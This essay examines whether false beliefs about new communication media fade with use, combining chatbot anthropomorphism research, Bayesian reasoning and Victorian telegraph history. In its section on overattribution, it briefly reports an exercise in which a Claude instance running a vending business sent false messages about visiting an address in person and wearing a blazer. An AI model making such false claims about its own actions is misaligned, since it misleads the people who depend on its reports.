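# Do public misconceptions about new communication technologies fade with familiarity?

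## What counts as a misconception and what counts as familiarity

A communication technology carries words, sounds or pictures to people who could not otherwise receive them. The telegraph, the telephone, film, radio, television and the internet each began as a novelty that few people understood. The latest is the chatbot, a computer program that replies in ordinary language. People have held false beliefs about all of these technologies. A common assumption is that people overrate a new medium at first, then learn from daily use what it can and cannot do, and drop their false beliefs.

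Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, stated this assumption in order to reject it. Their book opens with people who mistake media for real life, and an excuse for each: the children are young, the computer user is a novice, the television viewer is distracted. These excuses imply that the confusion is rare and can be "corrected with age, education, or thought". After thirty-five studies, Reeves and Nass concluded that it is common, that experts show it as well as novices, and that thinking does not make it go away. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, came to nearly the opposite view. CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the theory that grew out of Nass's experiments. Heyselaar repeated one of these experiments, first published in 1994, with students in 2022, did not find the effect, and proposed that people treat machines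 socially only while the machines are new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a related proposal, that people who deal with machines often enough develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people.

The word "misconception" tends to cover both people's false beliefs about a machine and their behavior toward it. These are separate matters, and most of this dispute concerns behavior.

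### Belief, reflex and misunderstanding

An explicit belief is what a person says is true when asked. In Reeves and Nass's opening story, for example, an adult showed preschool children a bag of popcorn on television and asked what would happen if someone turned the set upside down. Many answered that the popcorn would spill out. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, expressed an explicit belief about a chatbot in 2022 when he announced that LaMDA, the company's language model, was conscious. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) counts Lemoine as a sincere believer partly because of what he risked by making the claim. Lemoine sought legal representation for the model, and Google ended his employment.

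It is harder to tell what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious, because most of them risk nothing by saying so. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" may express. The list starts with pretence for gain. Peters's example is the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, which advertises an "empathetic friend" but denies on a help page that the product is sentient. Other attitudes include giving the answer that a survey seems to want, playing along as one does with a character in a film, and treating the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side without judging that it is. Belief proper comes after these, followed by delusion. Surveys have found large shares of respondents willing to grant chatbots some consciousness, but counting such answers mixes these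 attitudes together. If the count fell over ten years, people could have dropped a false belief or just stopped playing along.

Another category is the automatic social response, in which people treat a machine like a person without believing that it is one. Reeves and Nass describe a televised presidential debate in which a candidate left the podium and walked toward a questioner. Many viewers at home warmed to him because he seemed to come closer to them, though none of them would have said he was in the room. Courtesy is the everyday example with chatbots. doc.cc's *Our human habit of anthropomorphizing everything* reports a Nielsen Norman Group usability study in which people typed "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT out of habit.

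Reeves and Nass distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, the ascription of human traits, intentions or emotions to something that is not human. They thought sincere anthropomorphism was rare. Their participants did not notice that they were treating a computer socially, so the researchers could not rely on asking them. Instead, they compared ratings and found that people judged a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Later researchers use "anthropomorphism" more loosely. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites a proposal by Lombard and Xu that a "mindless" form dominates when a machine gives off many strong human cues, and a "mindful" form when the cues are few and people have to supply the human qualities themselves. A fluent chatbot gives off many cues, so it would be a strong trigger for the mindless form.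 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that users may keep responding as if to a person even when they know they are talking to an AI system. Thanking a chatbot is therefore not in itself a misconception, and it belongs in the discussion mainly because people so often read it as a sign of belief.

A functional misconception is a false belief about how a technology works or what it does with information. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research in which undergraduates pictured the internet as one huge information resource, with no sense of the infrastructure beneath it. A student with that picture has no reason to wonder who handles a request on its way. People have similar misconceptions about chatbots. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and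 Tavern Research, and found that 45 percent thought a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. People state functional misconceptions when asked, so these overlap with explicit beliefs, but in practice an engineer can settle most functional misconceptions.

### Use, upbringing and knowledge of the workings

"Familiarity" is just as loose a term. It can mean a person's own accumulated use of a technology, belonging to a generation that grew up after the technology became ordinary, or knowing how the technology produces its output. The claim that ordinary use corrects people's misconceptions is about the first of these, but much of the evidence people cite for it is about differences in something else.

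Heyselaar's replication compares one generation in 1994 with another in 2022. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of personal use, because the 1994 students already used computers daily and many wrote their own programs. Heyselaar adds that these students used computers for e-mail and word processing and had hardly ever encountered one that behaved socially. A definition of familiarity therefore has to specify the kind of use, since ten years of typing letters may teach people nothing about a machine that praises its user.

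Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, isolated the effect of upbringing more cleanly. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which ones were corrupting the young and which ones the respondents had grown up with. Social media was named as corrupting by 72.9 percent, television by 31 percent and radio by 5.3 percent. People were 56 percent more likely to condemn something they had not grown up with. General gloom about the young could not produce this result, because the analysis compared each person's answers with that same person's other answers. This is good evidence that alarm fades as generations replace one another. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions, since Protzko and Schooler take no position on whether any of the technologies does harm, and a fear can fade whether or not it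 was justified.

Later generations may not start with fewer misconceptions either. Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, cite studies in which children and younger adults anthropomorphise more readily than older adults. A comparison of ages at a single date cannot show whether the young will grow out of it.

Researchers use quizzes to test whether people know how a technology works. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants received an explanation of how a language model works and then answered questions about it, including whether it generates text by repeatedly predicting the next likely word, copying, using search engines, or following strict rules. Using chatbots does not seem to teach people how they generate text. In the Searchlight data, 28 percent of all respondents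 and 27 percent of regular users chose the word-prediction answer, while 44 percent of regular users chose the database answer. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know that chatbots can make things up (52 percent against 49). Frequent users did better on one item, about how a chatbot learns to write. The survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot rule out that some people learned from use while less-informed people became users.

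Some studies don't separate these kinds of familiarity. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react to nonsensical replies. People with a computer-science background or heavy experience of language models saw such a reply as an error and carried on, whereas novices saw it as the machine's own act and found it uncanny. The experienced group includes both people who studied how the technology works and people who had only used it a lot, so the apparent benefit of familiarity may not come from use alone.

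Awareness is different again, and it has grown fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 96 percent of American adults know at least a little about AI, and about half have heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), which also draws on Pew's work, reports that 49 percent have used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. Someone who has heard about AI and used a chatbot can still hold the database misconception.

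### How a chatbot produces a reply

Judging whether a belief about chatbots is false requires knowing how they work, which Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is in effect an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. They then train it further on sample instructions with good answers and on signals about which replies people prefer, which changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. After training, the weights stay fixed. When a user types a question, the surrounding software combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has fetched into one text. The model uses that text to compute a probability for each possible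 next token. A selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

Information can therefore be in three places: in the weights, as a compressed and imperfect residue of the training text; in the text the model is currently processing; and in outside stores such as logs and user profiles, from which the product can copy material back into the conversation. The 6 percent of Searchlight respondents who thought a person writes the replies were wrong, as were the 21 percent who thought the model follows a script of prewritten responses. The belief that "it learns from me as we talk" is true within one conversation, although the weights don't change. Over several weeks, it depends on whether the product keeps a profile. Neither "it remembers everything about me" nor "it remembers nothing" is true in general, and Lin would instead ask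 where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it.

The database belief is wrong about the model alone but partly right about a product that searches documents or the web before it replies. The answer that the survey scored as correct, that the system guesses which words come next, can also mislead. Lin lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception when people treat it as a full explanation, because it leaves out the later training and the tools around the model.

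### A yardstick for overattribution

Overattribution means crediting a system with more understanding, feeling, knowledge or commitment than the evidence supports. To measure it, a researcher needs to know how much the evidence supports, which is easy for some attributions. For example, a chatbot has had no childhood, even if it describes one. Shevlin recounts an exercise in which Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had a copy of it run a vending-machine business. The system produced false messages about having visited an address "in person" and about delivering goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

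"Understanding" is less clear-cut, because a survey respondent who says that a chatbot understands questions could be right or wrong depending on what they mean. Lin accepts that current models use information appropriately across many tasks but denies that they understand as people do, through a body and experience. Shevlin argues that words like "belief" and "desire" may fit such systems in a limited, graded sense, while nausea or pain probably depends on machinery they lack.

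Whether chatbots have any experience is in dispute. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI work, holds in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that they have none. He describes AIs as sequence completion engines, "internally hollow", and fears that training them to expect rights would make them much harder to control. That fear is about consequences, so it would stand whether or not chatbots have experience. Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, which Suleyman quotes and attacks, calls the question of the model's consciousness and moral status "deeply uncertain" and considers it live enough to warrant caution. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in any current chatbot, and Shevlin reports that they are deeply divided on the underlying theory. Both can be true, since a lack of evidence settles little when nobody agrees on what the evidence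 would look like. A chatbot's own statements hardly help, because people constantly write about their inner lives, and a model that learned from their writing would produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

A fair measure therefore has to separate users who are sure that a chatbot loves them, which goes beyond the evidence, from users who think it could have some form of experience, which is not clearly a mistake. Peters adds that a false belief can be reasonable. A newcomer who knows little about AI meets a machine that converses like a person and infers that it has a mind, as everyone does with other people. The test is whether the newcomer gives up the belief when contrary evidence arrives.

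### Beliefs that become true

The belief that popcorn would fall out of a television stayed false as televisions improved. Whether a belief about a chatbot's abilities is true can change, because the product keeps changing. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. PaperQA2, which finds and reads scientific papers before answering, reached 85.2 percent precision on questions about the research literature, compared with 73.8 percent for doctoral-level experts who had the internet and up to a week for each set of questions.

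Someone who assumed in 2022 that chatbots consult sources before they answer was wrong about ChatGPT at its release but would be roughly right about many products now, even if they had learned nothing in between. Conversely, a careful early user who learned from experience that a chatbot could not look things up, and never checked again, now holds an outdated belief. The gap between public belief and the facts may therefore narrow because beliefs changed or because the technology did, and researchers can tell which only if they record what the system could do when the question was asked.

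### Results that would count

If using a medium corrects false beliefs, the same people should give fewer wrong answers to the same checkable question after some months of use than before, and they should improve more than similar people who did not use it. The product should stay the same during that time, or the researchers should record how it changed. Comparing heavy and light users at a single date gives weaker evidence for or against this effect, because people choose how much they use a medium. Those who find a chatbot humanlike may return to it more often, and those it disappointed may have stopped using it.

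If the same users kept giving as many wrong answers over time, or gave more, that would count against the claim that misconceptions fade with familiarity. So would a decline only among people who had the technology explained to them, since that would suggest the explanation, rather than use, corrected their beliefs. If false beliefs disappeared only because younger generations replaced older ones, few people would have changed their minds, and daily use would not have corrected the misconception.

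Declining enthusiasm for a technology is weak evidence of whether misconceptions about it have faded, because a person can tire of a machine while still believing that it has feelings. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people talked repeatedly with a chatbot and rated it lower on intimacy and likability each time. This is a novelty effect, a strong early reaction that weakens with repeated exposure.

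## Why use might or might not correct a false belief

Daily use gives a person many chances to notice that a belief is false, but exposure alone isn't enough to correct it. The belief has to imply something the person can observe, the person has to see the opposite happen, and they have to conclude that the belief was wrong rather than blame something else.

A user who thinks that a chatbot only understands English can drop the belief after one question in Portuguese. Use provides no such test of some other beliefs. A user who thinks that nobody at the company ever reads the conversations will see nothing different on the screen when somebody does. A single wrong date would disprove the belief that a chatbot always gets its facts right, but a wrong date looks just like a right one, so the user won't notice the error without checking elsewhere.

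Use provides some evidence against the database misconception in Mishra's analysis. A database should return the same text each time someone asks the same question, while a chatbot often words its answer differently. But most people have little reason to ask a question twice, and those who do could assume that the database has changed. This may partly explain why regular users held the misconception about as often as everyone else.

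People can also see a prediction fail and keep the belief. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains this through auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect a belief to what a person expects to see. When the expectation fails, the person can put some of the blame on a side assumption. Gershman argues that this can follow from purely rational principles, as well as from the mental shortcuts or motivated reasoning commonly used to explain it. For example, a user who believes that a chatbot cares about her may get a cold reply and suppose that the company has changed its settings, which is reasonable because companies do change how their chatbots reply.

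### One silence and twenty replies

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change that an observation should make. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the belief is true ÷ its probability if the belief is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio far from 1 changes the belief a lot, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The probabilities in the following examples are invented.

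A television viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the presenter can hear her. She speaks to the screen, and the presenter doesn't respond. The probability of no response is 0.05 if the presenter can hear her and 1 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05. The odds that the presenter can hear her fall from 1:9 to 1:180, and her belief drops to about 0.6 percent after a single trial.

She could still rescue the belief in the way Gershman describes. Suppose she thinks presenters hear their viewers but are not allowed to answer on air, so that silence has a probability of 0.95 even if the presenter hears her. The same silence then lowers her belief only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

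A chatbot user might think there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot feels sympathy. When he describes a bad day, he expects an apt reply with a probability of 0.90 if the chatbot feels sympathy and 0.85 if it does not, because a system that learned from human writing will usually find suitable words either way. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so one apt reply raises his belief to 10.5 percent. If he gets twenty apt replies and treats them as independent, he multiplies his odds by that ratio twenty times, and his belief rises to about 26 percent. If the two probabilities were equal, no number of replies would change his belief.

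The rise to 26 percent depends on all twenty replies being apt. With these numbers, a chatbot without sympathy would give about three clumsy replies in twenty. A clumsy reply has a ratio of 0.10 to 0.15, so it cancels about seven apt ones. A user who counted seventeen apt replies and three clumsy ones would end at about 8 percent, slightly below where he started. This learning is very slow. If the chatbot feels nothing, it would take about 245 replies on average to shift his odds as far as one silence shifted the viewer's. If he overlooks or excuses the clumsy replies, his belief will grow stronger instead. Developers also work to make clumsy replies rarer, which removes some of the evidence that could have weakened the belief.

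Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) built a Bayesian model to assess whether AI systems are conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, they count a ratio of 1.5 as weak support, 3 as moderate, 8 as strong and 50 as overwhelming. On this scale, the viewer's silence, which favours "cannot hear" by 20 to 1, is between strong and overwhelming support, while the apt reply, with a ratio of 1.06, is below weak. The model uses 206 indicators, including some that a conversation cannot reveal, such as whether a system keeps an internal model of itself. The researchers found that the evidence was against consciousness in language models from 2024, though not decisively. Someone could chat with one of those models for years without coming across much of that evidence.

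### Why the replies do not add up

The same model wrote all twenty replies, so whatever made the first one apt will probably make the next one apt too. The calculation was therefore wrong to treat each reply as independent evidence.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 85 percent of chatbots without sympathy always reply aptly and the other 15 percent never do, while among chatbots with sympathy the split is 90 to 10. The first apt reply has the same ratio as before and raises the user's belief to 10.5 percent. He also learns from it that his chatbot is the kind that always replies aptly. Every later reply is then certain to be apt whether or not the chatbot feels anything, so his belief should stay at 10.5 percent however many he gets. Real chatbots are somewhere between this case and full independence, so a user who feels surer with every kind message is counting much of the same evidence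 again.

Repetition can also mislead in the other direction. If the presenter could hear the viewer but habitually ignored people, the viewer would learn little from a second silence. She would learn more by trying another presenter.

Users also apply likelihood ratios they learned from dealing with people. Between friends, kind words are fairly good evidence of sympathy. Suppose a chatbot user carries this over and assumes that the chatbot would give an apt reply with probability 0.90 if it felt sympathy and only 0.10 if it did not. One reply then raises his belief that it feels sympathy from 10 percent to 50 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out another Bayesian method for assessing AI consciousness, warns that a ratio calibrated on humans does not automatically transfer to systems with a very different body and organisation.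 It adds that a test that cannot be applied to a system should have a ratio of 1. A text chatbot has no face, for example, so the absence of a sad expression is not evidence for or against sympathy.

Using the chatbot does not correct a borrowed ratio, because it doesn't show the user how often systems without sympathy write kind replies. To learn that, he would need to observe some systems that he knew had sympathy and others that he knew did not. The viewer has a similar basis for comparison, because she has spent her life among people who can hear her and knows how they react. The chatbot user can observe only the system whose feelings are in question.

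### Three reasons to see something human

Bayes' rule does not explain why someone would start at 10 percent rather than at one in a million. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that whether people anthropomorphise depends on three factors: the knowledge that comes to mind first, the need to predict and control, and the need for company. Each factor has implications for how repeated use affects a belief.

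People know much more about being human than about being anything else, so they interpret an unfamiliar agent using what they know about humans. On this account, repeated use should reduce anthropomorphism to the extent that it gives people knowledge about machines to use instead. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, suggest that early encounters with a humanlike robot may prompt richer attributions because the robot is new and people know little about its category, and that more exposure and a better understanding of the mechanisms may later limit these attributions.

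Their example is a robot with eyes that moves away when a person approaches. One observer concludes that it is frightened and another that it is politely making room. An observer who knows robot design may infer that the robot doesn't use the eyes to see and that the designers added them to make people comfortable.

That last observer has learned how the robot works, whereas Phillips and de Visser mention exposure and understanding together. Chatbot users can easily gain exposure without understanding. They see only sentences, and until recently nearly every fluent conversation a person had was with another human. In each session, users therefore draw again on what they know about humans and learn little about language models. This factor implies that anthropomorphism should fall among people who study how the system works and change much less among people who only talk to it.

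The need to predict and control an agent, which Epley and colleagues call effectance motivation, leads people to ascribe human traits to it because doing so reduces their uncertainty about what it will do. This implies that anthropomorphism should weaken with use, as the agent becomes more predictable over some months, at least until the company replaces the model and users have to learn what to expect again.

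However, the same need could also strengthen anthropomorphism, because ascribing human traits to a chatbot often leads to correct predictions. A user who thinks a chatbot is eager to please will correctly predict that it will praise her draft, and she has no reason to give up a view that keeps working. But her correct prediction is poor evidence that the chatbot is eager, since training on people's preferred replies could produce the same praise without any eagerness. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study of text-based interactions in which familiarity and frequent use were associated with higher ratings of humanlikeness, and links this to users learning to predict the chatbot's behavior over time. This correlation does not show that use caused the higher ratings.

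People who lack contact with others are also more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more, felt more emotionally connected to them and trusted them more. The need for company doesn't depend on evidence about chatbots, so what people learn through use may do little to change it. Anthropomorphism could fall if the conversations satisfy that need, but the need could grow if they replace time with friends. Loneliness also complicates comparisons between heavy and light users. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, heavy users may anthropomorphise more as a group even if use has taught each of them something.

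The factors can have opposite effects on the same person. A programmer might know how language models work, live alone and talk to one every evening. Her knowledge and her long experience of how the system behaves should make her anthropomorphise it less, while her loneliness should make her do it more. The theory has no agreed weights for the factors, so it cannot predict the net result, and almost any trend could be made to fit it afterwards. The theory is easier to test by comparing groups, for example by checking whether lonely users change less than sociable users who talk to the same chatbot equally often.

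### Habits made for machines

People's behavior toward a machine may develop differently from their beliefs about it. Reeves and Nass held that people automatically respond socially to media and that experience does not stop this. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, accept that the responses are automatic but think their content changes.

Gambino and colleagues' argument relies on social scripts, which are remembered sequences of steps for familiar kinds of encounter, such as ordering a beer at a local bar. A script saves people from working out each step, and they can adapt it to new but similar situations. In the original theory, people apply their scripts for dealing with humans to computers without thinking. Gambino and colleagues propose that people with enough experience of machines develop separate scripts for them, and then apply these with just as little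 thought.

The proposal covers media agents, its term for technologies with enough social cues to seem like a possible source of social interaction. This excludes a stapler with googly eyes and any technology that only carries messages between people, so it applies to chatbots and voice assistants but not to an ordinary telephone line.

Gambino and colleagues suggest that these scripts develop with time, since people now deal with such agents often, and with the agent's social abilities, such as speaking or adapting to a particular user. They cite longitudinal studies in which people's responses changed in opposite directions. Serholt and Barendregt (2016) found that children's social responses to robots decreased over time, apparently because the robots did not meet their expectations. Kim and Lim (2019) found that people did not at first trust a collaborative smartphone agent or see it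 as a partner, but came to do so over two months. The scripts people develop for machines are therefore not necessarily colder.

This flexibility makes the proposal hard to refute, because both more and less social behavior can count as a new script. Gambino and colleagues accept that researchers still have to find out which scripts exist, and they call for studies that follow people over time. They also mention that, in experiments where participants did not treat a computer socially, they may instead have noticed that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one. Giving participants a second task could help distinguish a real habit from this deliberate effort, because a habit should persist under distraction, while people making an effort should return to the manners they use with other people.

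Even if people do develop such scripts, their beliefs may not become more accurate. For example, a user may make a habit of telling a chatbot his worries every night and still overrate it. Gambino and colleagues also raise the possibility that these habits spread, so that people start to treat each other as they treat computers.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, give a reason to expect some social responses to technology to last longer than others. They divide social cues into primary ones, such as a face, eye gaze or a human-sounding voice, and secondary ones, such as size or wording. They think people react to primary cues because of how humans evolved, that any one of these cues is enough to prompt a social response, and that secondary cues have less power. In one experiment they cite, people let a short robot come closer than a tall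 one in single trials, but the difference disappeared when the trials were repeated over three weeks. Experience may therefore weaken responses to secondary cues more easily than responses to primary ones. Lombard and Xu class language as a secondary cue, although they think responsiveness alone can be enough to prompt a social response. By their classification, a text chatbot that gains a human-sounding voice also gains a primary cue.

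They add that people with unrealistically high expectations respond less socially to a technology, because each disappointment reminds them what it is. This is a version of the learning argument in which the visible failure is a disappointment. It suggests that people will get fewer reminders from a chatbot that seldom disappoints them.

### Forecasts for repeated use

These ideas lead to different forecasts for people who use the same technology for weeks or years.

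| Idea | What should happen with repeated use | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from failed predictions | False beliefs fade quickly where failure is easy to see, as with a presenter who can hear viewers. Beliefs about a chatbot's feelings or the handling of data barely change. | Many regular users keep a belief that use plainly contradicts, or use alone corrects beliefs about data handling. |
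| Knowledge about humans comes to mind first | Anthropomorphism falls among people who learn how the system works and changes little among people who only use it. | It falls equally in both groups. |
| The need to predict weakens as the system becomes familiar | Anthropomorphism is highest at first, falls with use and rises again after a major update. | It keeps rising as users get better at predicting the system. |
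| Ascribing human traits helps people predict | Anthropomorphism holds steady or rises with use. | It falls even though it still helps users predict the system. |
| The need for company | Lonely users change less than sociable users who talk to the system equally often. | Both groups change by the same amount. |
| People develop separate habits for media agents | Behavior changes, settles into a pattern and stays that way when users are distracted. Beliefs may not change with it. | Distracted users go back to the manners they use with people. |
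| Primary cues have more lasting effects | Responses to a human-sounding voice or a face outlast responses to wording or size. | Both kinds of response fade at the same rate. |

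## The telegraph and the telephone

The electric telegraph sent pulses of current along a wire, and an operator at the far end turned them back into words. The first commercial lines opened in England in 1839 and in the United States in 1844, according to *The Electromagnetic Telegraph*, a technical history. Nobody surveyed the public about it, so historians rely on anecdotes, trade journals, company papers and asylum doctors' notes. These sources can show that someone held a belief, and sometimes that someone still held it decades later, but not how common it was.

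### Sauerkraut by wire

Many modern accounts of early misconceptions about the telegraph draw on Tom Standage's popular history *The Victorian Internet* (1998). Slightly Intrepid's blog post *Strange notions of the telegraph* (2013) quotes the main passage, which takes some examples from a magazine article of the same name without giving its date. In the article, one person imagined that the wires were hollow and that written messages shot through them like peas. Another decided that the wires were speaking tubes.

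His best-known story has a clearer origin. Futility Closet's *Customer Service* (2016) reproduces it from *Harper's New Monthly Magazine* of August 1873. Toward the end of the Franco-Prussian War, an old woman in Karlsruhe brought a dish of sauerkraut to the telegraph office and asked the operator to telegraph it to her son in Rastatt by Sunday. When he told her it was impossible, she asked how so many soldiers could have gone to France by telegraph. Harper's published the story about two years after the war and credited it to "the German papers", so its account was second-hand.

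The joke predates the war. In 1848 the London comic weekly *Punch* ran a piece about ordering food and drink by telegraph, whose writer claimed to be puzzled about how the goods would travel. Its entry in the index Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical, *Talking by Telegraph*, classes it as a "drollery". The same index lists *Telegraphic Caligraphy*, an 1856 *Punch* spoof in which a lady complains that her son's telegram is badly written and that haste is no excuse. Standage tells a similar story as fact, about a woman who received a telegram from her son asking for money and said that it was not in his handwriting.

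The story of the old woman of Karlsruhe is poor evidence that the incident happened, because it had circulated as a joke for twenty years before its supposed date. She may still have existed, and people may well have made the mistakes that comic writers made fun of.

But a man who really believed the wires were hollow could send telegrams for thirty years without learning he was wrong. He would hand in a sheet of paper, and his brother in another town would receive one, just as the theory predicts. The only clue would be the handwriting, because a clerk at the receiving office wrote out the message. The mother in Standage's story notices this clue and concludes that somebody is trying to cheat her. Gershman describes this kind of response, in which a person keeps the belief and blames something else.

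A mother who refused to send money on the strength of an unsigned telegram misunderstood how telegrams worked, but her caution was sensible. Unlike a letter in familiar handwriting, a telegram did not show who had sent it. Marvin (1988), in *When Old Technologies Were New*, a history of early electric media, argues that new media can upset the customary ways of telling truth from deception.

The speaking-tube theory, by contrast, came closer to the truth in 1876, when the telephone began to carry voices along wires. In May 1880 the *Kumara Times* in New Zealand reprinted an English magazine's *Tales of the Telegraph*, which includes a joke about an old woman who complains about the talk she hears coming from the wires. By then some wires did carry talk, and people could not easily have told which ones by looking at them.

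### A refusal by wire

People could test one doubt about the telegraph, whether it worked at all, and Samuel Morse gave them the chance. In the spring of 1844 he was building an experimental line from Washington to Baltimore with money from Congress. WETA's *What Hath God Wrought* (2024) describes how his assistant Alfred Vail met the Baltimore trains at Annapolis Junction, where the wire then ended, and telegraphed the passengers' news ahead to the Capitol. One passenger gave Vail a sentence about three cheers for Henry Clay and was amazed to find it waiting for him in Washington. On 1 May the news that the Whig party had nominated Clay for president arrived 64 minutes before the train. The passengers had not believed that the telegraph could beat them until they heard newsboys selling the news they were carrying.

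The Democrats met in Baltimore at the end of the month, a few days after the line reached the city. They nominated James K. Polk for president and Senator Silas Wright for vice-president. Morse, who was at the Capitol, told Wright of his nomination, and Wright declined. Morse telegraphed the refusal to Baltimore within minutes of the nomination. According to WETA, the convention mistrusted the message, adjourned for the day and sent a delegation to Washington by train, where Wright confirmed his refusal. The convention then chose George Dallas instead.

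Accounts differ on the date and on how Wright's refusal was confirmed. *The Electromagnetic Telegraph* dates the nomination to 27 May and describes the convention waiting for a messenger from Washington. According to Jacksonian America's *The 1844 Democratic National Convention* (2024), Wright declined twice by telegraph and then sent representatives to Baltimore with a letter. *James Pinckney Henderson to Sam Houston, May 29, 1844* settles the date. In this letter Henderson, a Texan diplomat in Washington, writes that he has just seen the telegraph's report of both nominations and that Wright is said to have refused. All three later accounts agree that the convention did not act on the telegram until a person or a letter confirmed it.

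Henderson passed on the telegraph's news the same day without any sign of doubt, so not everyone shared the convention's caution. The delegates may have wondered whether the operator had the right man, or whether Wright meant it, rather than doubting the machine itself. By one account, they then spent some time urging him over the wire to change his mind, which suggests they were also reluctant to accept his answer.

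A forty-mile train journey was enough to settle the delegates' doubts. Few politicians turn down a nomination, so a faulty machine or a dishonest operator was unlikely to have produced a refusal by chance. Wright's confirmation that he had refused was therefore strong evidence that the telegraph worked, and the whole convention learned of it at once. A congressman who had ridiculed the invention the year before told Morse that he gave in.

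### Distrust that was partly earned

In Britain, distrust lasted much longer. *Telegraphy is an occult art* (Noakes, 1999) describes how the engineer Cromwell Varley and his colleagues tried to win over the public. In 1850 *The Times* judged the telegraph "comparatively a failure" as a business, something that people wondered at but neglected. In 1855 another engineer, William Preece, complained privately that his company's secrecy about its methods led people to doubt the telegraph and use the post. In 1864, a quarter of a century after the first commercial line, an editorial in the *Telegraphic Journal* still described "erroneous views and prejudices" among the public.

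Some of that distrust was well founded. More than a third of the submarine cables laid between 1850 and 1860 soon stopped working, including the Atlantic cable of 1858, whose failure ruined the company that had paid for it. An investor who said in 1859 that an Atlantic cable would be unprofitable had good evidence for that view. It was out of date by 1866, when more accurate measurement and better construction had given engineers two working Atlantic cables. People who then came to trust the cable had not necessarily been wrong before.

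The experts also held false beliefs. According to *The Electromagnetic Telegraph*, most of the telegraph's pioneers were among the many people in 1845 who had no idea how an electric circuit worked. Ohm had published the correct account in 1827, but hardly anybody believed him. Noakes describes electricians of the 1840s and early 1850s who tasted the current to check whether a cable was intact. The telegraph worked anyway, because its operators needed to know only which action produced which signal, and its customers needed to know even less.

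### The spiritual telegraph

Spiritualism, the practice of communicating with the dead through mediums, reached Britain from America in the early 1850s, while telegraph companies were still trying to persuade the public that they could send messages. Noakes shows how closely spiritualists modelled their practice on the telegraph. At a séance, the spirits rapped out messages as Morse's instrument did, and some participants thought of themselves as the positive and negative parts of a battery. In 1849 a Methodist minister in America, impressed by a séance, telegraphed a friend that God's telegraph had outdone Morse's.

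Most spiritualists understood what the telegraph did, and it made messages from the dead easier for them to accept. They reasoned that if an invisible force could carry words hundreds of miles, distance and invisibility were no longer objections to such messages.

Varley is the strongest counterexample to the idea that understanding a technology protects people from such beliefs. He was chief electrician of Britain's largest telegraph company and worked on the Atlantic cables of the 1860s. During the table-turning craze of the early 1850s, many people thought that electricity moved the tables, but Varley knew enough to satisfy himself that electrical forces were too weak. Yet after his wife appeared to develop the powers of a medium, he became convinced that the spirits were real.

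In 1867 Varley took battery cells and a magnetised coil to a dark séance in New York to test the spirits. The medium was Kate Fox, with whom spiritualism had begun. As he worked on the circuit, he sometimes touched a wire by accident and asked the spirits which way the current was flowing through his body. He then struck a light and checked. He recorded ten correct answers. If there were only two possible directions, a guesser would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. Spirits, trickery, or cues that Varley gave without noticing could each explain the correct answers, and his test could not show which was responsible. Varley dismissed trickery because he believed that nobody could see the circuit in the dark.

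People who doubted a telegraph message could check it against news that came by another route, as the Democrats did in 1844. Varley looked for a similar check on messages from the dead, giving weight to those containing facts that he believed only he and the dead person had known. But he had no other way to reach the sender and confirm the message.

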